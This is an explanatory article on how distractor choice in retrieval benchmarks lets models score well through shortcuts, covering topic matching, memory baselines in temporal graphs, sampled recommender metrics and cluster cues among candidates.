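# Shortcut learning in retrieval benchmarks: how the choice of distractors can let models pass without matching content

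## What does a retrieval benchmark measure, and what counts as a shortcut?

Retrieval is the task of finding the item in a collection that matches a request, such as the web page that answers a typed question or the known molecule that produced a laboratory measurement. Researchers compare retrieval models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with known answers. Each case has a query (the input to match) and a candidate pool (the items the model ranks for that query). The benchmark's builders label one candidate as the correct item, which papers usually call the positive. The other candidates are distractors, also called negatives or decoys.

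A retrieval benchmark measures whether a model ranks the correct item above the distractors in the pool. A high score is meant to show that the model matched the content of the query to the content of the correct item, but if the distractors are poorly chosen, the model can score well without doing so.

### Ranks, metrics and chance

A model ranks a pool with a scoring function, a rule s(q, c) that turns a query q and a candidate c into a number. The rank of the correct item is 1 plus the number of distractors with a higher score. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Web Scale on a Budget*, start from this definition to predict search results over 100 million images from a small sample. Take the query "When did the Eiffel Tower open to the public?" and a pool of five sentences, with invented scores:

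| Candidate | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower needs new paint about every seven years. | 0.83 | 1 |
| The Eiffel Tower opened to visitors in May 1889. (correct item) | 0.78 | 2 |
| The Louvre opened as a museum in 1793. | 0.41 | 3 |
| The Danube flows through ten countries. | 0.12 | 4 |
| Yeast makes bread dough rise. | 0.05 | 5 |

One distractor outscores the correct item, so the correct item has rank 2. Recall@k is the share of queries whose correct item ranks in the top k, so this query is a miss at k = 1 and a hit at k = 2. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages 1/rank over the queries, which gives partial credit when the correct item ranks below first, here 1/2. If the correct items for two more queries ranked 1 and 4, Recall@1 would be 1/3, Recall@2 would be 2/3, and MRR would be (1/2 + 1 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58.

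*Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (2026) uses the name Hit@k for what others call hit rate or Success@k. This metric equals Recall@k when each query has one correct item, but with several the two can differ, depending on how a paper defines Recall@k. Tatar and Şener (2026), in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval*, define it as the fraction of the correct items that reach the top k, while *UniRank* (2026) defines it as finding at least one. A query with two correct documents, one of them in the top five, has a Recall@5 of 0.5 by Tatar and Şener's definition and 1 by *UniRank*'s.

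A benchmark also needs a rule for tied scores. *Separability Is Not Alignability* (2026) resolves ties in favour of the correct item, which would give a perfect result to a model that scored every candidate the same, though its authors checked and found that ties were very rare. The benchmarks in *Do Temporal Link Predictors Need Learned Memory?* (2026) count each tied distractor as half a place, so the same model would rank the correct item third in a pool of five.

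Random ordering puts the correct item at each of the n ranks equally often, so the chance level of Recall@k is k/n. *MassSpecGym* (Bushuiev, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2024) reports random scores that can be checked against this formula. In this benchmark for identifying molecules, the query is a tandem mass spectrum, which records the masses of the fragments into which a molecule breaks, and the pool holds up to 256 molecules. For a full pool, k/n is 0.39, 1.95 and 7.81 percent at k = 1, 5 and 20, and random ordering scored 0.37, 2.01 and 8.22 percent.

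In a second version of the task, where every candidate shares the correct molecule's chemical formula, random ordering reached 3.06 percent at k = 1. Pools are still capped at 256 candidates, but fewer molecules qualify, so some pools are smaller. Chance for the whole benchmark is the average of k/n over its queries, where n is the pool size, so a few small pools can raise it considerably. For example, if one query in ten had a pool of four and the rest had 256, chance at k = 1 would be about 2.9 percent.

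MRR also has a chance level, (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n)/n. This is 0.46 for five candidates and 0.024 for 256, so an MRR of 0.4 is below chance with five candidates but well above it with 256. For this reason, *EdgeReMIND* (2026) warns against comparing MRR across datasets with pools of different sizes. In a two-way test, a model picks between one right and one wrong candidate, so guessing is right half the time. Beňová, Gregor and Šimko (2026), in *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, treat such tests as ranking with a pool of two. On SVO-Probes, a benchmark of captions and photographs, the image–text model CLIP preferred the right pair in 82.0 percent of two-way choices. When CLIP ranked all 13,285 images for each caption, its Recall@1 was 8.7 percent.

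### Where distractors come from

Random distractors are the easiest to produce. The builder draws them from the collection without regard to the query, as Tatar and Şener did for scientific claims. Each of their pools holds the documents labelled as evidence for or against one claim, filled up to 100 with documents drawn at random from a corpus of 5,183.

Hard distractors resemble the query or the correct item. One way to find them is with a retriever. For its French reranking tests, *MTEB-French* (2024) ran BM25, which scores documents by the words they share with the query, and took the ten highest-ranked documents without a relevance label. In *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026), each query describes a research problem, and the correct item is a paper from another topic whose idea helps to solve it. Three retrievers supplied candidates, a language model then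 rated the usefulness of each from 0 to 3, and only papers rated 0 or 1 became distractors.

Builders can also design a distractor to differ from the correct item in one detail. In SVO-Probes, the wrong image differs from the caption in its subject, verb or object. Beňová and colleagues also study SugarCrepe, which pairs an image with a wrong caption that adds, replaces or swaps an object, attribute or relation.

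In mass spectrometry, decoys are usually chosen to match the correct molecule on some property. Bushuiev and colleagues sampled molecules with the same mass as the correct one, because a chemist can work out the mass from the measurement anyway. Generating decoys by machine is a newer method. *MS-AGG* (2026) describes pools for the same benchmark whose decoys came from a small neural network, trained on known structures and then sampled for new ones. It also uses pools matched on mass and pools matched on formula. Nearly all of the spectra are the same across the three versions, but a model faces a different problem in each.

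In temporal graphs, which record who interacted with whom and when, the choice of distractors can change the task substantially. The query is a person (or account, or page) and a time, and the model must rank possible partners for the next interaction. *StreamTab* (2026) compares three ways of choosing the wrong partners. Random sampling draws them from all possible destinations. Historical sampling draws pairs that have interacted before but do not interact now, and inductive sampling keeps only those historical pairs that were still unseen at a cutoff before the test period. A model may be able to reject random partners just by recognising which pair has interacted before. This does not help with historical sampling, because the wrong pairs have interacted before too. *StreamTab* therefore treats the choice of distractors as part of the definition of the task.

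All of these are test distractors, but models are also trained with distractors. In contrastive training, the standard method for retrievers, the model learns to score the correct item higher and the training distractors lower. These distractors are often just the correct items of other queries in the same batch. Changing the training distractors changes the model itself, while changing the test distractors changes only what the score measures. The two sets need not resemble each other. The model in *EdgeReMIND* is trained with 20 distractors per query from its own sampler, but on one dataset it is tested against 1,000 that the benchmark's builders generated in advance. Jung and colleagues intend hard test distractors to keep a model from succeeding through topical similarity alone, and hard training distractors to keep it from learning to rank by surface similarity.

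A distractor that actually matches the query is a false negative, and a model that ranks it first loses credit for a correct answer. Mining distractors makes false negatives more likely. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) cites an estimate that 70 percent of top-ranked unlabelled passages were matches.

### One pool per query, or one corpus for all

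*MTEB* (2022), a widely used collection of text benchmarks, contains both arrangements. Each query in its reranking tasks comes with its own list of candidates, while all queries in its retrieval tasks share one corpus, which the model searches in full for each query.

The difference in difficulty can be large. When Tatar and Şener ran one model, BGE-M3, on the same 300 claims, Recall@5 was 0.930 in the pools of 100 and 0.720 over the full corpus. The corpus contains every document that a model could confuse with the evidence, while a random draw of about a hundred has roughly a one-in-fifty chance of including any given one.

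Benchmark builders still have good reasons to use a separate pool of candidates for each query. PubChem, the largest source of molecules for MassSpecGym, lists 118 million molecules, which is too many to rank for each spectrum. Jung and colleagues rank 151 papers per query because a person or an automated method has judged each one, while the wider corpus may contain relevant papers that nobody has checked.

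A model can score well without using the query when each query has its own candidate pool, but this is nearly impossible in a shared corpus. Suppose it ranks items by some property of their own, such as length. In a shared corpus, the ranking is the same for every query. With 300 queries that each have a different answer, the top item can be correct for at most one of them, and Recall@k cannot exceed k/300. (The property could still help a model that does use the query, if it separated documents that answer some query from documents that answer none.) With separate pools, this limit doesn't apply. If the correct item is the longest candidate in every pool, choosing the longest is always correct.

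### Scoring alone and reading the list

Which of these shortcuts a model can use depends on the input it receives when scoring a candidate. A dual encoder converts the query and each candidate into separate vectors and scores each pair by their dot product. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026), in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, explain that the candidate vectors can be computed in advance, so a search takes only one pass over the query and a fast lookup. However, each document has to fit into a single vector. A cross-encoder reads the query and candidate together as one text, which is slower but captures finer detail. Both models score one candidate at a time.

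Any model of this kind scores each candidate independently of the rest of the pool, so its scores cannot depend on whether four candidates resemble one another and the fifth does not. But it can still score some candidates higher regardless of the query. If all query vectors have a part u in common, every score includes the term u · v, where v is the candidate's vector, and that term depends only on the candidate.

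Listwise rerankers, in the sense used in *Re³Rank* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026), take in several candidates at once and can compare them. A language model that picks from lettered options works the same way. *Multimodal Reranking Is a System One Decision* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) used one model, Qwen3.8-27B, to measure the effect of seeing candidates together. On a set of image-retrieval tasks, a faster retriever supplied 16 candidates per query, and its own top choice was correct 74.85 percent of the time. Qwen3.8-27B was correct 76.76 percent of the time when it saw all 16 together and chose one, and 69.50 percent when it answered yes or no for each candidate separately.

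That gap is not evidence of cheating. Liu and colleagues suspect that the separate yes/no answers lack a common scale, and a smaller model trained specifically to score candidates one by one reached 78.36 on the same lists. Comparing candidates is a sensible way to choose, but a model that reads the list also has access to cluster cues, which are whatever information about the answer the candidates' similarities to one another may carry.

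### What makes a rule a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of shortcuts, defining them as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learns position and ignores shape, but new pictures with the same layout can't reveal this because the network still does well on them. When the shapes move, it drops to guessing.

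In a retrieval benchmark, the way builders assemble the candidate pools has the same role as the layout. A shortcut is a rule that scores well on those pools without the content matching that the benchmark is meant to test. This definition depends on the benchmark's purpose, and Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution depends on the observer. Matching topics is the right behaviour for software that files documents by subject, but it is a shortcut on a benchmark whose builders offer the score as evidence that a model can find the one passage that answers a question.

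Retrieval shortcuts fall into two families. Rules in one family do not use the query. They may rely on cluster cues, or on a construction artefact, a trace of how the builders collected or generated the candidates. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the text strings encoding the candidate molecules, without the spectrum, reached a Recall@1 of 99.66 percent, because the correct string was often formatted differently from the rest. Sensible precautions can also create artefacts. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) collects the top 100 documents for each query and, if none of them is correct, appends a correct one in place 101. A model that had access to the length of the list could answer every query with 101 candidates by choosing the last one.

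Rules in the other family use the query, but only to match its topic, domain or type, which is called coarse matching. A query-blind baseline, a model or rule that ranks the candidates without seeing the query, will not detect coarse matching, because it can score at chance on a benchmark that topic alone would solve. In the Eiffel Tower pool, a rule that looks for any sentence about the tower narrows five candidates to two and can then only pick between them at random. A random draw of distractors would very probably replace the sentence about paint with one on another topic, such as volcanoes, and the same rule would then find the answer without using the words "open to the public".

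## Why can random distractors be beaten by topic alone?

A model can find the answer by topic alone whenever the correct item is the only candidate on the query's topic. With random distractors, how often this happens depends mainly on the size of the pool.

### The chance of coming first

For a given query and model, let x be the probability that a random distractor outscores the correct item. The correct item ranks first only if none of the N distractors outscores it, which happens with probability (1 − x)^N if the distractors are independent. On average, Nx distractors outscore it, so its expected rank is 1 + Nx.

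| Random distractors | Comes first, x = 0.001 | Expected rank, x = 0.001 | Comes first, x = 0.0001 | Expected rank, x = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 90.6% | 1.10 | 99.0% | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 11 | 36.8% | 2 |

A model with x = 0.001 ranks ten times as many items above the correct one as a model with x = 0.0001. With 99 distractors, both models score well, and their success rates differ by about eight percentage points. With 10,000, the weaker model almost never succeeds, while the stronger one succeeds more than a third of the time.

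The formula applies to one query at a time, but a benchmark's score is an average over queries. Suppose x is 0 for half the queries and 0.002 for the other half. The average x is again 0.001, and putting that average into the formula with 10,000 distractors gives 0.0045 percent, but the correct item actually comes first for about 50 percent of queries.

Meivar and Avidan saw the same effect when they tested five image models on ILIAS, a benchmark for finding photographs of particular objects among up to 100 million distractors. With the best model, DINOv3-L, a correct image stayed in first place for 55 percent of queries, even with all 100 million distractors. A formula that used the same x for every query predicted a score of almost zero. The remaining queries failed gradually, so the score fell by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in distractors and never levelled off.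 DINOv3-L had a mean average precision (a measure similar to MRR, for queries with several correct items) of 0.374 against 5 million random distractors and 0.266 against all 100 million. Across the five models, scores were 0.08 to 0.13 higher with the smaller pool than with the full one.

The formula (1 − x)^N for the chance that the correct item comes first assumes that the distractors are independent. The expected rank of 1 + Nx doesn't require this, because averages add up however the distractors depend on one another. Suppose the distractors come in groups of ten near-copies that either all outscore the correct item or all score below it. With x = 0.001 and 1,000 distractors, the expected rank is 2 with or without the groups. But the correct item comes first 37 percent of the time if the draws are independent and 90 percent of the time if they are grouped, since there are then only 100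 separate chances for a distractor to outscore it. On ILIAS, the formula for independent draws was within a few percent of the measured curve at 100 million distractors, so dependence hardly mattered there.

### A model that knows only the topic

Suppose a collection covers 1,000 equally common topics. A model scores each candidate 1 if it is on the query's topic and 0 otherwise, and it breaks ties at random. It cannot distinguish between two items on the same topic.

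When the correct item is pooled with 99 random distractors, none of them shares its topic in 90.6 percent of pools, so the model is certain to be right. In another 9.0 percent, exactly one distractor shares the topic, and the model guesses correctly half the time. Including the few remaining pools, its Recall@1 is 95.2 percent. If all 99 distractors shared the topic, its Recall@1 would be 1 percent.

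A model that matches content perfectly would score 100 percent in both pools. A model that matches only the topic would score less than five points lower in the random pool, but 99 points lower in the same-topic pool.

If a topic makes up a share p of the collection, the topic-only model's chance of success against N random distractors is (1 − (1 − p)^(N+1)) / ((N + 1)p). With 10,000 random distractors and p = 0.001, this is about 10 percent, because around ten distractors share the topic. A large random pool can therefore also expose the shortcut, but it takes much more computation. The shortcut is also weaker for broad topics. If a topic covers 5 percent of the collection, the model scores only about 20 percent against 99 random distractors.

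The number of distractors therefore sets how fine a distinction the benchmark can test. To do well against 99 random distractors, a model has to narrow the collection to well under one percent of its items. It doesn't need to rank the items within that fraction.

### Remembering who has met before

In temporal graphs, a coarse cue is whether two parties have interacted before. By 2022, trained models had near-perfect scores on many temporal graph benchmarks. In *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction*, Poursafaei, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested how much of that performance a model could get from memory alone. Their baseline, EdgeBank, has no trained parameters. It stores the pairs that have interacted and predicts a link for any stored pair. One version keeps every pair, and another keeps only those from a recent window as long as the test period.

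The study compared EdgeBank with five trained models on 13 datasets, including Wikipedia edits, flights and United Nations votes. Each real link had one distractor pair. The metric was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a real link outscores a distractor, so guessing gives 0.5.

A randomly drawn partner is usually a stranger, because most possible pairs in these graphs never interact, so EdgeBank rejects the pair. It may remember historical distractors, which here come from the training period, and inductive ones, which first appeared during the test period. On LastFM, where the links are users listening to songs, the AUC scores were:

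| Model | Random | Historical | Inductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAWN | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| EdgeBank, unlimited memory | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| EdgeBank, recent window | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| TGN | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| DyRep | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| JODIE | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| TGAT | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With random distractors, both versions of EdgeBank beat four of the five trained models. With historical distractors, CAWN dropped from first place to last, and TGN moved into first. Averaged over all 13 datasets, CAWN's score fell from 0.91 to 0.67, and the score of EdgeBank with unlimited memory fell from 0.74 to 0.45.

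The version with a recent window fell only from 0.76 to 0.74 on average under historical sampling. Many historical distractors are old pairs that are no longer in its window. Inductive distractors are recent by construction, and the score dropped to 0.48 against them.

Poursafaei and colleagues also found that the models whose results tracked EdgeBank's most closely lost the most under the harder sampling. This supports the explanation that the models had relied on memory, though the correlation is based on only five models. The inductive results need careful interpretation on some datasets, because the procedure added random pairs when there were too few suitable ones. On Social Evo., a record of which students in a dormitory were near each other, random pairs made up 85 percent of the supposedly inductive distractors.

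The meaning of "inductive" varies between papers. In *Base3*, Kondrup (2025) uses "inductive sampling" to mean sampling people or pages that the model never saw in training, whereas Poursafaei and colleagues mean unseen pairs. Base3 combines EdgeBank with two other untrained rules, based on popularity and on shared recent activity. On a cryptocurrency dataset where 12 percent of the test pairs were new, its MRR was 0.773, against 0.763 for the best trained model in the comparison. On a review dataset where 98.7 percent were new, its MRR was 0.108, against 0.521 for the best trained model.

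### Results from 2026, and a second change in the distractors

Newer models still lose much of their lead over EdgeBank when the distractors change. In *Your Temporal Link Predictor Is Blind to Who Is Active*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the three kinds of sampling on the same 13 datasets. They report average precision, on which guessing scores about 50 percent in this setup. On Wikipedia with random distractors, the trained model DyGFormer scored 99.05 percent and EdgeBank 90.37. With historical distractors, they scored 76.01 and 73.35, which cut DyGFormer's lead from almost nine points to under three.

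The ranking of the models also changes with the sampling method. Zhang and colleagues ranked 13 methods on each dataset, with 1 as the best rank. TPNet's average rank worsened from 2.6 under random sampling to 5.1 under historical and 6.0 under inductive sampling, while EdgeBank's improved from 11.4 to 9.3 and then 8.5.

These comparisons can change who starts the interaction (the source node) as well as how familiar the wrong partner (the destination node) is. Random sampling replaces only the partner, but historical and inductive sampling draw whole pairs. A model may be able to reject one of these pairs because its source has been inactive for weeks, regardless of the partner.

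Zhang and colleagues built a score with fewer than 20 parameters that uses only the source's recent activity and no information about the destination. With historical distractors, it reached 93.19 percent on LastFM, compared with 81.61 for DyGFormer, and it beat both DyGFormer and TPNet on four of the five datasets where they tested it on its own. With random distractors, the real link and its distractor share a source and a time, so the source's activity cannot separate them.

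Zhang and colleagues treat activity as useful information that earlier models lacked. A bank predicting which of many possible payments will happen next needs to know which accounts are active. But if the query is a fixed person at a fixed time and the model must pick the partner, the person's activity adds the same amount to every candidate's score and doesn't change the ranking. For that retrieval task, a high score from source activity is no evidence that the model can match a person to a partner. Historical sampling thus removes the memory shortcut but introduces one based on source activity, so the drop in score from random to historical distractors doesn't measure only reliance on memory.

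Yu and Ha (2026), in *Back to All-Entity Ranking*, separated these effects by keeping the source and the real interaction fixed and changing only the distractors. On LastFM, users had previously interacted with 81.6 percent of the correct partners in the test, but only 12.2 percent of random distractors. They then tested CRAFT-R, a trained model that receives a count of past interactions, against 20 distractors at a time, where guessing would give an MRR of about 0.17.

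CRAFT-R scored 0.957 when the correct partner was familiar and every distractor was new. When the correct partner was new and every distractor was familiar, it scored 0.059, which means it ranked the correct partner last almost every time. It scored 0.404 when all candidates were familiar and 0.345 when all were new. The model had therefore learned something about which partner a user would choose, but much less than one would infer from the 0.957 score alone.

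Past interactions are still a useful predictor. People do return to the same songs and pages, and a good model should use that. But Yu and Ha argue that a single score mixes the easy task of separating familiar from unfamiliar partners with the harder task of choosing within each group. Drawing every distractor from the user's own history does not solve this problem, because whenever the correct partner is new, a model can find it by choosing the only unfamiliar candidate.

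### Why a small sample can reverse the order of two systems

A small random pool can make every system look better and also change their order, so the top scorer may not be the best system. Research on recommender systems, which rank a catalogue of films or products for each user, has shown this. To save computing time, researchers in that field often rank the correct item against about a hundred random items instead of the whole catalogue.

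Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, a summary of their 2020 paper, illustrate the problem with three invented systems. Each ranks a catalogue of 10,000 items for five queries with one correct item each. They then average the results of 1,000 repeated draws of 99 random distractors:

| System | Rank of the correct item for each query | MRR, full catalogue | MRR, 99 random distractors |
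|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.010 | 0.630 |
| B | 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0.010 | 0.336 |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.101 | 0.325 |

System C is about ten times better than the others on the full catalogue but comes last on the sample. More repetitions would not help, because the sample results are already averages over many draws.

The reversal follows from the law at the start of this section. If the correct item is at rank r in a catalogue of n, r − 1 items score higher, so a random distractor outscores it with probability x = (r − 1)/(n − 1). In a catalogue of 10,000, that probability is 1 in 9,999 at rank 2, so the correct item nearly always comes first in the sample. At rank 100 it is about 1 in 100, so on average about one of the 99 distractors scores higher, and the correct item comes first 37 percent of the time.

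On the full catalogue, moving from rank 100 to rank 2 raises the reciprocal rank from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50. In the sample, the same improvement raises it from about 0.64 to 0.995, a factor of less than two. System C's one excellent answer therefore adds little to its score, and system A wins by being moderately close every time.

Coarse matching might produce ranks like System A's. A model that reliably finds the right one percent of the catalogue, but can't order the items within it, would rank the correct item somewhere in the top 100 for every query. When the distractors are a small random sample, such a model would score almost as well as one that finds the exact match.

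Whether the order reverses depends on the sample size. In the example, A leads with 200 sampled items and C leads with 500. The order is even less stable for Recall@10, and *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling* (Rendle, 2019) found that about 5,000 of the 10,000 items were needed for reliable results. AUC is the exception because it doesn't emphasize the top of the list. Moving an item from rank 101 to 100 raises AUC as much as moving one from 2 to 1, so its expected value is the same for any sample size. With a single distractor, every metric that distinguishes first place from second puts systems in the same order as AUC.

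Krichene and Rendle found the same problem with real recommenders on film ratings. The worst system would have appeared to be the best on sampled versions of recall and other metrics that favour the top of the list. *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation* (2021) extends the finding to models that predict a user's next item from a sequence. Sampling popular items more often, which might seem more realistic, did not bring the order of the models closer to the one obtained by ranking all items.

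### Can a correction rescue the sampled score?

One reply is that a sample is enough to estimate the full result. Krichene and Rendle propose scaling up the correct item's rank before computing the metric. If the item has rank s among m random distractors, its estimated rank in a catalogue of n items is 1 + (n − 1)(s − 1)/m. With 99 distractors from a catalogue of 10,000, each distractor ranked above the correct item represents 101 items, so a sampled rank of 2 becomes 102.

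In their experiments, this simple correction identified the better of two systems more often than the raw score did, although the estimates varied more between samples. They still recommend ranking the full catalogue where possible. An item ranked first in the sample is still ranked first after the correction, whether its true rank was 1, 2 or 100. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation*, call this loss of accuracy at the top of the list a "blind spot". They developed a better estimator and conclude, more optimistically, that sampling can become a reliable tool.

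Meivar and Avidan found the same problem on ILIAS. When they counted the distractors ranked above each correct image in a random 5 percent sample, they overstated the score at 100 million by 0.037 to 0.068. They therefore fitted a curve to each query's highest distractor scores and extended it to the correct image's score, much as engineers estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a shorter record. This reduced the average error to 0.005. The sample must be uniformly random, so the first five million files of a collection sorted by date would not be suitable.

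A second reply is that many comparisons don't need a correction. The five image models ranked in the same order against 5 million random distractors as against 100 million, even though every score was too high with the smaller set. Yu and Ha tested six models on four datasets, and only four of the 60 pairwise comparisons came out differently with 20 random distractors than with the full catalogue. In those four, the two models' sampled scores were within about 0.012 of each other. An uncorrected sample can therefore be adequate for telling apart systems that differ widely.

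Testing with 20 distractors is less reliable for measuring the size of an improvement. Adding the count of past interactions to CRAFT raised its MRR on Reddit by 0.044 with 20 distractors and by 0.172 on the full catalogue. On LastFM, the same change raised MRR by 0.261 with 20 distractors and by 0.096 on the full catalogue.

*Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020) found that results from sampled items came closer to those from ranking all items as the sample grew. It advises against sampling on small datasets and suggests using around 1,000 items where sampling is unavoidable.

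The full ranking can also be a flawed standard, because a catalogue contains false negatives, which are items that a user would have liked but never tried. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) points to a simulation in which sampling popular items more often may have reduced the bias from these false negatives. Agreement with the full ranking is therefore good evidence about a sampled score only if its labels are accurate.

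These corrections all estimate how a model would do against more items from the same source, so the kind of distractor stays the same. If that source has hardly any items on the query's topic, a model can reach the corrected score by matching topic alone, just as it reached the original one.

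## How can hard distractors reveal the answer without the query?

Hard distractors, the obvious remedy for topic matching, can introduce another shortcut. Candidates that resemble the correct item usually resemble one another too, while random distractors mostly don't. These similarities, the cluster cues, can reveal the answer to a model that never sees the query.

### Finding the group

A pool of 100 candidates might contain the correct item, nine hard distractors that resemble it, and 90 random distractors. If any two of the first ten have a similarity of 0.8 and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1, each of those ten has an average similarity to the other 99 candidates of (9 × 0.8 + 90 × 0.1)/99, or about 0.16. Each random distractor has an average of 0.10. Ranking the pool by this average puts the ten similar candidates first, in random order.

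Recall@1 is then 10 percent instead of 1 percent, and Recall@10 is 100 percent instead of 10 percent. MRR rises from 0.05 to 0.29. A rule that ignores the query would get a perfect score on a benchmark that reported only Recall@10.

The answer and its hard distractors form a group of similar candidates, which narrows down the answer more when there are fewer hard distractors. With m hard distractors, a random guess within the group is right with probability 1/(m + 1). If a pool of 100 candidates has one hard distractor and the rest are random, a model can find the one similar pair and guess correctly half the time. If all 99 distractors are hard, the group is the whole pool, so finding it doesn't help.

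The calculation assumes that the random distractors include no dense group. If a tenth of the collection covers one popular topic, about nine of the 90 random distractors will belong to it. The model then has to choose between two groups, unless the hard distractors are noticeably closer together than those nine.

### Picking the answer inside the group

Many builders make hard distractors by starting from the correct item. *Distractor Generation in Multiple-Choice Tasks* (Alhazmi, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) surveys such methods for exam questions. Some pick words whose vectors lie close to the answer's, and one method for biology picks concepts that share some of the answer's properties but differ in at least one key relationship. These methods can leave the correct item in the middle of its distractors.

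Suppose the correct item is "The Eiffel Tower opened to visitors in May 1889", and a builder writes three distractors by changing one detail in each: "opened" to "closed", "May" to "June", and "1889" to "1901". Each distractor differs from the correct sentence in one detail, but any two distractors differ from each other in two, because each has its own change and lacks the other's. Each of the original details appears in three of the four sentences, but only the correct sentence contains all three details.

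With nine such edits, the correct item's average distance to the other candidates is 1. Each edit is at distance 1 from the correct item and 2 from each of the other eight edits, so its average is (1 + 8 × 2)/9 = 17/9, or about 1.89. Picking the most central candidate therefore gives the answer without the query, and raises Recall@1 from the 10 percent expected by chance to 100 percent.

With k edits of the correct item, each edit's average distance to the other candidates is 2 − 1/k, while the correct item's is 1. Two edits are therefore enough to identify the correct item as the most central candidate, since its average distance is 1 and each edit's is 1.5. With a single edit, both candidates have the same average distance, so picking the most central one doesn't work on two-way tests like SugarCrepe.

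Exam writers have known about the central candidate for decades and call the effect convergence. In *Convergence principles*, White and Zammarelli (1981) proposed three set-theoretic rules for deducing the answer from the options alone, applied them to two intelligence tests, and reported an experiment that supported the idea. Guides for medical exam writers still warn about it. WashU's *Writing Assessment Questions* lists it as a flaw when the correct answer has the most elements in common with the other options, and a handout from NCCPA (2021), which certifies physician assistants in the United States, gives the same warning about repeated terms.

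The result of 100 percent depends on several assumptions:

- Each edit changes a different detail. If all nine change only the year, every candidate is at distance 1 from every other, and the cue disappears.
- All edits count equally. A real similarity model may treat "opened" and "closed" as almost the same and "Eiffel Tower" and "Louvre" as far apart, which blurs the centre.
- The model isolates the group first. Averages over the whole pool include 90 distances to random distractors, and ordinary variation in those could hide a gap that comes from only nine distances.

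The central rule can also pick the wrong answer. Smith's *Multiple-Choice Answers* (1998) printed only the answer options for five questions from an Ohio high school graduation test and invited readers to guess. One set of options was 2 5/8, 3 3/8, 3 7/8 and 2 7/8 inches. The rule would pick one of the last two, since each has a whole number and a fraction that appear in other options, but the correct answer was 2 5/8.

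### When the correct item is the odd one out

Benchmark builders also choose distractors that are close to the query, and then the correct item isn't necessarily in the middle of the candidates. Geometry shows when it will be. If the items are points in a high-dimensional space and the candidates lie in random directions from the query, those directions are nearly at right angles to each other. By Pythagoras, two candidates at distances a and b from the query are then about √(a² + b²) apart.

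If nine distractors lie at distance 1 from the query, they are about 1.41 from one another. A correct item at distance 0.5 is about 1.12 from each of them, which makes it the most central candidate. At distance 2 it is about 2.24 from each of them, which makes it the odd one out. The table gives the average distances for this and other ways of choosing nine distractors, all without random distractors in the pool:

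| How the nine distractors arise | Average distance, correct item | Average distance, a distractor | Rule that finds the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single edits of different details | 1.00 | 1.89 | Most central |
| Edits of the same detail | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |
| Neighbours of the correct item, in random directions | 1.00 | 1.37 | Most central |
| Neighbours of the query, correct item half as far away | 1.12 | 1.38 | Most central |
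| Neighbours of the query, correct item equally far | 1.41 | 1.41 | None |
| Neighbours of the query, correct item twice as far | 2.24 | 1.51 | Odd one out |
| Rewordings of one wrong answer (1 apart, and 2 from the correct item) | 2.00 | 1.11 | Odd one out |

The correct answer is therefore most likely to be the odd one out in the benchmarks most strongly designed to defeat surface similarity. In the benchmark by Jung and colleagues, the correct paper is on a different topic from the query, while all 150 distractors look relevant to the query. If most distractors come from the query's own field, the correct paper could be the outlier in many pools. Ranking the candidates by their average similarity to one another would test this prediction, which is based on the benchmark's design.

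One of Smith's exam items has the same structure. The answer was the Northwest Ordinance, and the other options were three famous founding documents: the Declaration of Independence, the U.S. Constitution and the Bill of Rights.

Random distractors weaken this rule, although they make the dense group useful in the first case. Suppose a pool holds nine distractors near the query and 90 random ones, and the correct item is as far from the nine as the random ones are. A model that finds the dense group can only rule out those nine items and guess among the other 91, which gives a Recall@1 of 1.1 percent.

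A model also needs to know which rule applies, because choosing the most central candidate fails when the answer is the odd one out. But builders usually make all of a benchmark's pools by the same procedure, so a few labelled examples may be enough to show which rule works.

### Which models can use the cue

Only a system that compares candidates can use these cues at test time. Such systems include listwise rerankers, language models that read all the options, and any program that rescores the candidates by their similarity to one another.

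TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) explain in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that many of the benchmark's reference answers were paraphrases of each other, which helped with grading free-form responses. In the multiple-choice version, one correct answer appears with four or five wrong ones, and a model can do much better than chance by avoiding the wrong answers that reword each other. The original code computed each answer's probability separately and took the highest, so the model could not compare them. Later users began to show all the options at once, which let models use this cue.

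Evans and colleagues doubt that models had relied much on the odd-one-out cue. They made a new version with one right and one wrong answer per question, and nearly all the models they tested scored higher on it. They argue that if the extra wrong answers had been helping, capable models should have done better on the old version. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because guessing is right half the time with two options but at most a fifth of the time with five or six. A model could therefore have gained from the cue in the old version and still scored higher on the new one. Scores on the two versions correlated very closely, which is better evidence that the cue had not distorted comparisons between models.

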